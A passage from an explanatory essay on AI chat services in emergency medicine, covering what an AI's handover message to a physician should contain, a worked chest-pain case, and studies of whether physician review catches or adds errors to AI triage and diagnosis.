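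Software has an advantage in a handover because it can block a message whose severity field is empty, but only if someone has created that field. Google's g-AMIE fills in every heading of its note, yet Vedadi and colleagues describe a note that didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care.

### What an AI's handover has to add

Lynn (2019), in *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, argued that any transfer of care from one caregiver to another is a handover, even if one of them is a computer. An AI's output should therefore meet at least the standard that physicians apply to each other. His example of a failure is a program that reports only that it has detected sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), with a severity score of 20. This leaves out which measurements changed, how fast, and whether treatment helped, so a physician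 who takes over when the patient gets worse lacks that information. Lynn did not test his argument in an experiment, and he was writing about programs that analyse hospital measurements. The argument applies at least as well to a chat, where the physician has no chart to consult.

An AI's handover message needs four items beyond the human standard, because an AI makes errors that a colleague would be less likely to make or could be questioned about more easily.

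The handover has to separate what the patient said from what the AI inferred. If the patient says he has had pain "since dinner" and the AI writes "pain for two hours", it has guessed when he ate. Over the phone, the AI may also transcribe the patient's words wrongly. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) examined words that a language model dropped, changed or added, and speech that it assigned to the wrong speaker. If a patient's wife says "I had a stent last year" and the AI assigns her words to him, the record will wrongly show that he has a heart condition.

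The message also has to list what the AI hasn't asked. A physician who reads a summary that doesn't mention allergies may assume that the patient has none.

The handover must include any advice the patient has already received, when it was given, and whether the patient has followed it. Otherwise, the physician may contradict the advice without noticing.

Finally, the handover message should include how certain the AI is and what would change its assessment. The model's own confidence rating is unreliable, since the chatbots in the psychiatric study described earlier reported high confidence in every emergency they missed. The message can instead give the reason for the escalation, such as a fixed rule or a disagreement between two models, and list the missing facts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends a short record of the inputs, the evidence and the constraints the system checked,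 rather than a persuasive explanation. A fluent paragraph arguing for a diagnosis of indigestion could mislead a hurried physician more than a plain list would.

### Errors in AI-written handover notes

Studies of AI-written notes in emergency departments suggest which of these items a model is likely to get wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised the physician's notes for 100 patients who had gone home. Two reviewers compared each summary with its source and found only 33 free of errors. Ten contained inaccuracies, 42 contained invented information and 47 left out something relevant.

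The 42% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would invent something in normal use. Of the 48 inventions that the reviewers categorised, 15 filled gaps where the researchers had removed identifying details. Another 11 were follow-up appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged. The omissions, most often of findings from the physical examination, are more worrying for a handover. One summary left out that the hospital had activated its stroke team. Most errors could have done little harm (the average score was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7), but a low average doesn't rule out a rare error that could injure somebody.

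Physicians also leave things out, but Williams and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4 with them. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written notes with physicians' notes. Three emergency physicians rated one of each for 50 patients admitted to a New York hospital. On a five-point scale, the AI's notes scored lower for usefulness (4.04 against 4.36) and safety (4.06 against 4.50). They contained incorrect information more often (9.6% against 2.0%), mostly because of faulty logic and rarely because the AI made something up. The reviewers didn't expect any of the errors to threaten a patient's life.

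Automated scores instead ranked the AI's notes well ahead of the physicians', partly because they measured similarity to reference notes that the research team had prepared, and the model had trained on notes prepared in the same way. A service shouldn't accept such a score from a vendor as evidence of safety. The AI's unfavourable comparison with physicians is more credible because the first author works for a company, Abstractive Health.

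In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), physicians at another New York hospital judged GPT-4's summaries during their shifts and had safety concerns about 6% of 50 cases. Eight of their comments disputed how the AI had described the patient's stability, measurements or tests. Stability, which a receiving physician most urgently needs to know about, was a common subject of dispute.

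*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for AI. Emergency physicians compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o with those by physicians, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4o's summaries as more accurate (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) and preferred them in 50 of 99 cases, against 38 for the physicians' summaries and 11 ties. But they could check both summaries only against the old records that GPT-4o had received, so a physician who included something new learned from the patient may have lost points for it. With an earlier version of the prompt, GPT-4o also mistook past events for the present one, until the researchers added examples.

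All these models date from 2024 or before, and newer ones may do better. None of the studies tested a handover from a patient's own chat, where no clinician has written anything yet. A designer can avoid many of the errors by having the model write less. In the New York system that Hartman and colleagues tested, ordinary code copied the laboratory results, vital signs and medicines, and the model wrote only the narrative parts. In a chat service, code can copy the patient's exact words, the times, the address and the advice on the screen. The model then writes only its inferences, which the physician knows to treat with suspicion.

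### A 58-year-old with chest pressure

Suppose Martin Hale, aged 58, opens a chat with a regional service that has a direct link to the dispatch centre. Dr Keller is the physician on duty for live takeovers, and Dr Osei is the shift lead.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 21:14:05 | Mr Hale opens the chat, and the AI asks for his name, age, phone number and address. |
| 21:15:10 | He reports chest pressure, which triggers a fixed rule. |
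| 21:15:12 | The AI alerts the dispatcher, shows him the standard instruction and sends Dr Keller the message below. |
| 21:15:41 | The dispatcher sends an ambulance. |
| 21:15:48 | Dr Keller accepts the case. |
| 21:15:50 | The chat shows her name and role, and tells him that she is about to phone. |
| 21:16:05 | She reaches him by phone. |
| 21:17:40 | She has confirmed the key facts, and the software sends her corrections to the crew. |
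| 21:24:30 | The ambulance crew arrives. |

This is the full message:

> Martin Hale, 58, has a possible heart attack. Please accept this case and phone 555 0142 now. He is in the third-floor flat at 14 Mill Lane. His words at 21:15:10 were, "Tight pressure in my chest since dinner, bit in my left arm. Sweating. Probably the curry. I'm on a tablet for blood pressure." At 21:15:12, the AI alerted the dispatcher and advised him to unlock the front door, then sit down and rest, and to keep the phone free. He has not confirmed doing any of this. The AI infers from "since dinner" that the symptoms began about 19:30, and from the arm and the sweating that the cause is more likely his heart than his stomach. It has not asked about breathlessness, fainting, back pain, earlier heart disease, allergies, other medicines (including blood thinners and erection drugs), or whether he is alone. The fixed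 rule for chest pressure requires an ambulance, but the cause is uncertain without an ECG. Tearing pain or pain in the back would suggest a torn aorta. Relief from an antacid would not rule out a heart attack. If you do not accept by 21:16:12, the alert will also go to Dr Osei and Dr Brandt.

The time to human, measured from Mr Hale's report to Dr Keller's acceptance, is 38 seconds. Reading the whole message would take most of a minute, so she reads the top line, accepts, and reads the rest while the phone rings. The ambulance leaves before she accepts. Under sign-off review alone, the woman in the earlier example waited 37 minutes for the advice to call an ambulance.

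The slowest part was the start, when the AI took about a minute to collect his name and address. A registered user could confirm them with one tap. The opening screen could also have a box for the main complaint, so that the rule can trigger while the user is still entering an address.

On the phone, Dr Keller asks Mr Hale when the pressure began, without mentioning the AI's estimate of 19:30. He says he ate late and the pressure began at 20:45. If she had asked him whether 19:30 was right, he might have agreed out of politeness. In I-PASS, the receiver repeats the facts back to the person handing over. Here the AI is handing over and might just confirm its own mistake, so Dr Keller checks the facts with the patient.

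She then asks the questions the AI hadn't. He has no allergies and takes no blood thinners, but he took sildenafil, an erection drug, the evening before. Sildenafil can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when combined with nitroglycerin, which ambulance crews often give for chest pain. The crew receives this warning before arriving.

### Three ways the handover can fail

**The connection drops.** Suppose Mr Hale's chat goes silent at 21:15:30. The ambulance keeps going and Dr Keller phones him as planned. If he doesn't answer, the dispatcher tells the crew he may have collapsed. If he returns to the chat, he should first see that an ambulance is on its way. Restarting the questions would suggest that the service had lost his case.

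If Dr Keller's connection drops for more than a few seconds, the software alerts the shift lead, who takes responsibility until the connection returns or another physician accepts the case. In case the AI fails, the separate program that monitors for failures must also keep a list of open red-flag cases, with phone numbers and addresses, that the dispatcher can access.

**No physician accepts within 60 seconds.** At 21:16:12, the alert goes to Dr Osei and Dr Brandt as well, and the dispatcher phones Mr Hale and stays on the line. The alert does not go to every physician at the start because each could then assume that somebody else had answered.

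If each physician accepts within a minute 90% of the time, independently of the others, 174 of the 1,740 escalations in the earlier example would go past the first minute and about two past the second. The real numbers would be higher, because physicians tend to be busy at the same time. After two minutes, Dr Osei either leaves a less urgent patient or tells the dispatcher that no physician will join. If no physician joins, the crew works from its standing instructions. During the wait, the AI shouldn't promise that a doctor will be there shortly or fill the time by discussing diagnoses.

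The 60-second limit is a choice, and no study supports that exact figure. A shorter limit would interrupt more physicians for cases that a colleague was about to accept. A longer limit would be tolerable only because the ambulance doesn't depend on it.

**The physician disagrees with advice already given.** Mr Hale received the standard instruction to unlock the front door. He lives on the third floor, and the door the crew needs is at street level. Dr Keller doesn't want a man with a possible heart attack to climb three flights of stairs.

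The doctor has to withdraw the AI's advice explicitly, because a patient who hears two instructions may try to follow both. She tells the patient not to go down to unlock the door, despite the instruction in the chat, and asks whether he has already done so. If he has, she asks how he felt on the stairs. She removes the instruction from his screen and asks the dispatcher to have a neighbour let the crew in. The software records the disagreement so that the service can rewrite the instruction for people who live in flats. If the advice had concerned a drug, she would also need to know the dose and when he took it.

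Disagreement about the ambulance needs a stricter rule. Dr Keller may think the curry caused the symptoms, but she can't rule out a heart attack by phone. The service should let her cancel the ambulance only after speaking to the patient, and only by telling the dispatcher herself.

### Why a consumer chatbot can't simply call an ambulance

Mr Hale might instead have typed the same words into ChatGPT. According to a former dispatcher writing in Police1, general chatbots can't call or text 911, the US emergency number, or silently notify a dispatch centre. The article describes four obstacles.

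- Location: the chatbot often has no address to which a crew could go. An internet address may lead to a hotel's network or a server in another state, and the device may be borrowed.
- Routing: an American emergency call has to reach the centre that covers the caller's location. A company with users everywhere would have to find the right one among thousands of small centres.
- Call-back: dispatchers phone back when a call breaks off or a detail is missing. A chat account may have only a throwaway email address.
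- False alarms: a model may take a dark joke or a song lyric for a suicide note and send police to somebody's home. People already make false reports to send armed police to a victim's address, and automatic calls could give them another way to do it.

The large number of users makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, 100 of which involve a true emergency. If it detects 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations, it will place 90 justified calls and about 1,000 false ones a day.

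The regional service avoids most of these problems by asking for the address and phone number first and working with a single dispatch centre. The former dispatcher suggests how general chatbots could come closer to this. Users could choose to create a safety profile with a verified phone number and address. A chatbot could connect them to a crisis counsellor, who would decide whether to call 911. Dispatch centres could accept AI alerts as data, separate from calls, and decide what to do with them.

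The simplest suggestion is a button that dials the emergency number from the patient's own phone. The chatbot helps him confirm his address and prepare for the dispatcher's questions. For a patient with chest pressure, this is probably the best option available now, but it fails if he is too ill or too embarrassed to press the button.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature for conversations about self-harm. Adults can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify, while ChatGPT still encourages users to contact emergency services themselves. Android Authority reports that trained human reviewers decide whether to notify the contact. A friend may be able to stay with a suicidal person, but can do much less for somebody having a heart attack.

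### From the physician to the crew, the hospital and back to the AI

When the crew reaches Mr Hale at 21:24:30, Dr Keller tells the paramedics what she has confirmed and which questions remain open. They take over the hands-on care, and she remains responsible for her orders as long as she directs the paramedics. If a different doctor is the tele-emergency physician, Dr Keller must first hand the case to that doctor, who must explicitly accept it.

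From then on, the crew is the link between the patient and the physician. Vicente, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Experience of Using Video Support in Ambulance Care*, interviewed ten physicians who supported ambulance nurses by video in southern Sweden. The physicians stressed that the nurse has to introduce them to the patient, and they worried about insulting the nurse by taking over too much of the conversation. Some complained that the device started slowly and had poor sound, and they wanted access to hospital records on it. The patients in that project didn't seem to need urgent care, so a slow start would matter more for Mr Hale.

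Information often gets lost when ambulance crews hand patients over to the hospital. Paramedics care for the patient before they write their record, so it may not exist yet when the emergency department makes its decisions, according to *Canadian Paramedic User Requirements for Speech Recognition-Aided Documentation*. A structured spoken handover helps. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover* covers 107 handovers from ambulance crews to a German children's emergency department, with and without ISOBAR, a format related to SBAR. By the end of the study, crews passed on 22% more of the key information, and the receiving physicians remembered 16% more. Following the format exactly made no significant difference, so a crew shouldn't delay a handover to get the order right.

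The service can also send the AI's message to the hospital before the ambulance arrives, but only with Dr Keller's corrections in it. If the original were sent, hospital staff would think the pressure began at 19:30 and would not know about the sildenafil. The corrected fact should replace the AI's guess at the top of the record, with the original kept underneath for audit. Once a hospital doctor has accepted Mr Hale, the software records the time and closes the case for the remote service.

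Some patients later return to the AI. Suppose that Mr Hale goes home after treatment for a heart attack, with two drugs that prevent clots, and that his hospital physician wants the AI to check on him. She isn't handing over responsibility, since the AI can't accept it. She is giving it a limited task, and has to write down:

- what the AI should ask, and on which days
- which answers need a human, and how quickly
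- who will act on them, including at night and during holidays
- what happens if he doesn't answer
- when the task ends

In his case, the AI might ask about chest pain, bleeding and missed tablets on days 1, 3 and 7. Black stools can mean bleeding in the gut, so the AI passes any report of them to a nurse at once. If he misses a check-in, somebody phones him the same day. If he has new chest pressure, the whole sequence starts again, beginning with the ambulance, without the AI first trying to reach the physician who set the task. The AI also needs his hospital diagnosis, because otherwise it would rely on his earlier explanation that a curry had caused his symptoms.

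## Whether the physician's review catches errors

Under sign-off review, the patient's safety depends on the physician finding errors in the AI's work. She can fail by missing an error or by changing something that was right. A study that reports only one of these failures can't show whether her review helps.

### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A physician reviews every case, corrects 60% of the errors and overturns 2% of the 950 correct answers. She removes 30 errors and adds 19, which leaves 39. If she overturns 4% of the correct answers instead, she adds 38 and leaves 58, more than the 50 the AI made alone.

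| AI's errors | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she overturns | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 19 (2%) | 39 |
| 50 | 30 (60%) | 38 (4%) | 58 |
| 10 | 6 (60%) | 20 (2%) | 24 |

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if c × e is greater than w × (1 − e). If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and she corrects 60% of them, review helps only if she overturns less than about 3.2% of the correct answers. If a better model makes only 10 errors, the limit falls to 0.6%. A physician whose rates of correcting and overturning stay the same then introduces more errors than she corrects, as the last row of the table shows.

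This arithmetic counts all errors equally, but in triage some are worse than others. Suppose the 30 errors she corrects are patients whom the AI would have left at home with a serious illness, and the 38 she adds are people she sends to hospital unnecessarily. Her review has then raised the number of errors but probably done more good than harm. A service should therefore count the cases where she raises the urgency separately from those where she lowers it.

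Few services know how often their own physicians catch the AI's errors or how often they make wrong changes. In Google's g-AMIE study, the physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse in about a fifth of cases.

### Dispatchers who ignored correct alerts

The best-known trial in emergency care found that dispatchers trusted the software too little. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran at Copenhagen's emergency service from September 2018 to December 2019. The software listened to calls and recalculated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. When the software identified a suspected cardiac arrest, it was decided at random whether the dispatcher saw an alert on the main screen or the alert stayed hidden. Dispatchers could ignore an alert,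 but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software identified a possible arrest that the Danish register later confirmed. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software had identified the arrests about 20 seconds earlier. In 22 calls, the dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen but still did not recognise the arrest.

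The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that about 82% of the alerts were false and that the software explained none of them. Across all the calls it processed, the software caught more arrests than the dispatchers (85.0% against 77.5%), but only 17.8% of its alarms were correct, compared with 55.8% of theirs. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest.

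The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. A standard calculation puts the true effect between about 2 points worse and 7 points better. The software was also unavailable for a quarter of all calls during the trial.

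Such software has spread since then. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a later review, describes AI-assisted dispatch systems in use around the world, but still reports that dispatchers miss up to 25% of arrests during the first call. It cites an analysis of 108,607 recorded Copenhagen calls as evidence of machine learning's potential. Such an analysis can show that software detects arrests, but the randomised trial tested whether dispatchers then act differently and found that they mostly did not.

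A designer could make the alert harder to ignore by attaching a task to it. The screen could prompt the dispatcher to ask whether the patient is breathing normally, instead of announcing a suspected cardiac arrest. The question takes seconds, and the answer would rule out many false alarms before an ambulance leaves. Nobody tested this version in Copenhagen.

### Physicians who accept wrong advice

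Trials of language models have mostly looked for the opposite failure, automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

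Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The averages probably understate the harm from each flawed recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound. If the whole loss came from the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. Every participant had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten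 times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below what the professionals achieved on their own.

Experience only partly helps physicians catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A service therefore can't solve the problem simply by assigning review to its most senior physicians.

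These experiments included far more errors than a working service would tolerate, affecting half of the recommendations in Pakistan and 12 of 40 mammograms. A physician who sees one error in 20 cases has less reason to stay alert, so she may catch a smaller share of them. It's also possible that she would catch more, because real consequences for patients could make her more careful than a test would.

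*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in a real clinic, compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the history, diagnosis, tests and treatment did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the AI's text wholesale, but we would expect the same result if they had paid little attention to the chatbot's clinical suggestions, as in Copenhagen.

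### One study that measures both failures

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question on their own first, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

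The published counts also show how the AI would have done alone. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians managed with its help:

| | AI right (644) | AI wrong (92) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

If the physicians are treated as reviewers of the AI's answers, they caught 34% of its errors and rejected about 10% of its correct answers. Physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with the AI, while the AI alone made 92. These results can be cited to support either using AI to assist doctors or having it work alone.

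The AI's score probably overstates its ability, because the questions came from public test collections that may have been in the training data of its underlying model, Llama-4 Scout. A Llama 4 version of the system answered 62.2% correctly on case reports published after the training data ended, but that test required free-text answers, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The physicians also reviewed dermatology questions, without a patient to talk to or an emergency to recognise.

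### Virtual visits at Cedars-Sinai

Real visits give a better idea of what a physician can add. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, runs a virtual clinic with the chatbot company K Health. Patients answer about 25 questions in five minutes. The AI then proposes diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a physician sees the patient by video. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's proposals with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits from the summer of 2024.

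Experienced physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. They rated the AI's as potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the treating physicians' in 4.6%. They rated the two equally in about two thirds of visits, the AI's better in 20.8%, and the treating physicians' better in 11.3%.

K Health built the AI and paid for the study, and its employees helped judge the cases. The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The sample also favoured the AI, because the study covered only kinds of symptoms on which the AI had done well before and left out 133 visits in which its confidence was too low for it to make recommendations. The study provides little evidence about emergencies, since most of the patients had coughs, sore throats or urinary symptoms.

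The study also did not test review, because physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's proposals and nobody knows how many did. In weighted figures, the judges rated the AI's recommendation potentially harmful in about 13 visits, and in about 8 of those they rated the physician's decision potentially harmful too. The estimate is based on only a few cases, but it suggests that physicians and the AI often make errors with the same patients, which would make review a less reliable safeguard.

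Physicians lost points in the ratings mainly for skipping tests, departing from guidelines and failing to refer patients for care in person, and they sometimes overlooked red flags such as eye pain in a contact-lens wearer. The AI lost points for sending people to the emergency department unnecessarily. It also did worse when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, or when the physician could see something that the chat hadn't recorded. A physician who reviews a finished transcript neither hears the changed story nor sees the patient, so she has only the information the AI had.

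### An OpenAI model on emergency-department cases

A comparison on emergency patients came out in *Science* in April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, took the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians each proposed diagnoses from the text available at three points in the visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could hardly ever guess. These are the shares of cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

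| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was largest at triage, where the least information is available, and information is also scarce in remote care. Given the triage figures, o1 must have been right more often than the physician in cases where only one of them was right. A physician who reviewed o1's diagnoses at triage and overruled it whenever they disagreed would therefore make the diagnoses less accurate.

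But triage is different from diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues point out that decisions in emergency departments are mostly about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In a separate set of teaching cases, an earlier version of o1 was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The Boston comparison used only text, so the physicians could not use what they would have seen and heard at the bedside. The two raters gave the same quality score only 54% of the time.

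Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, an independent expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that nobody had analysed where the model, o1, fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. A reviewer needs that information more than the model's average performance, so that she knows which cases to read slowly. Newer models probably do better on such cases than o1, which dates from December 2024, but she couldn't tell from a higher average where they still fail.

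### Review as a formality

Two critiques from 2026 argue that physicians can't do what regulators expect of them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026, *The BMJ*) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. It argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention and often can't see how the software reached its result.

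In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that physician oversight is symbolic because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to quick approvals. They add that even a better reviewer who sees one case at a time couldn't notice that the AI does worse for a particular group of patients. In poorer countries, where a clinician may be responsible for enormous numbers of patients, they think requiring a human to be constantly available is unrealistic and may even add risk. They propose treating the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and making institutions liable.

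Both pieces argue from the conditions of clinical work and don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. The dermatology study provides some evidence that review can catch errors when physicians have something to check the AI's answer against and time to check it. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they were right, the AI was wrong and its sources didn't seem to support it. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, defend oversight for another reason: a physician can fit the decision to the patient's preferences, which AI systems often overlook. They accept that oversight becomes a formality if a clinic uses the AI's speed to give each physician more patients.

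### Physicians who lower the AI's accuracy

A stronger objection is that even careful review may make care worse. The *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and his colleagues relies on two research reviews, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining humans and AI improved results where humans alone had outperformed AI alone, but worsened them where AI alone had done better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than medical AI alone.

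The essay gives two causes. People, especially highly trained experts, tend to overrule an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, so a reviewer overturns more of its correct answers. People also lose skills they no longer practise, so the reviewer catches fewer of its errors. Researchers have found this loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. On those cases, Brodeur and colleagues give median scores of 74% for physicians without the model, 76% for physicians with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians had access to better answers but mostly didn't use them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but the combination was still not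 clearly superior to the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

By the essay's own account, most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and some recent studies still found physicians equal to AI or better, for example on cases with atypical features. Other replies concern what the studies measure. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that the emergency-department comparison tested second opinions on paper, not real-time decisions or patient management. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argues in CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* that the right choice depends on the patient's values, as the AMA also argues. His example is whether to treat a slow-growing prostate cancer or only monitor it.

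Patients' preferences matter more in treating prostate cancer than in most triage, since nearly everyone with a heart attack wants an ambulance. In emergencies, the physician's main advantage is information. She can phone the patient, hear how breathless he is and ask what the AI forgot to ask. A reviewer who only reads the transcript mostly adds a second opinion based on the same facts, and research on combined performance suggests that this does harm when it comes from the less accurate party. A service with limited physician time should therefore have physicians review fewer cases and talk to those patients, rather than read every transcript.

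### Remedies

If the physician records her own view before seeing the AI's, the AI can't influence that view. Physicians in the dermatology study did this, but in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer. It is also unclear whether the order matters much, since AI improved diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first also takes up most of the time that sign-off review saves. Its one solid advantage is that the service has a record of both opinions and can later check which was right. The method may be impossible in live consultations, because the AI's suggestions arrive while the physician is still asking questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested such a system and reports a signal of overreliance.

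**Showing physicians the AI's reasons** has worked poorly as a way to catch errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

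Sources can mislead in the same way. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already inclined to believe the AI may have rated its sources more favorably. Still, the results are a reason to give reviewers the same plain list of facts as in a handover message.

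**A second system warns the physician.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such warnings with 72 physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from other families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. Other models can also spot planted errors more easily than errors that all models share. In the asthma scenario described earlier, six models gave the same unsafe kind of answer, so a traffic light built from them might well have shown green.

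**The AI can withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain.** For example, when the chance that a patient needs the emergency department is neither low nor high, the Cedars-Sinai system only suggests considering a referral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding uncertain advice "increases false negatives", or missed cases, which is a drawback in emergency care. A service that withholds advice should treat these cases as escalations, so that a physician who sees no recommendation knows she has to assess the patient from the beginning.

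**The service caps the caseload.** The evidence for a cap is indirect. The judges in the study by Zeltzer and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each visit, and in 116 of 284 visits two of them still disagreed so much that a third had to join. A physician with two or three minutes can't review a visit as thoroughly. At the 9 minutes per review assumed earlier, the cap would be six cases an hour. When more cases arrive, the service would have to add staff or let patients wait. But more time alone isn't enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice.

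The service can mix invented cases, each with a known mistake, into the physicians' queue and count how many mistakes they catch. The software must block these cases from reaching a patient or a dispatcher. If a service reviews 1,000 cases a week and adds 20 planted ones, physicians spend about three hours a week on the planted cases. After five weeks, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the service but not an individual physician. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because they know any case could contain one.

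Wrong changes are harder to measure. In the example above, review helps if physicians overturn 2% of the AI's correct answers but not if they overturn 4%, and estimating rates this low takes about 1,000 cases in which the AI was right. The service can find these cases among its ordinary patients once later records have confirmed the AI's assessment. If the service didn't measure wrong changes, physicians could improve their catch rate simply by changing more of the AI's answers.

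### Who answers for an error nobody had time to find

Suppose a service gives each physician three minutes per case, and the AI's note leaves out the back pain that a patient mentioned in the chat. The physician reads the note but not the whole transcript, and approves advice to rest at home. The patient has a torn aorta and dies.

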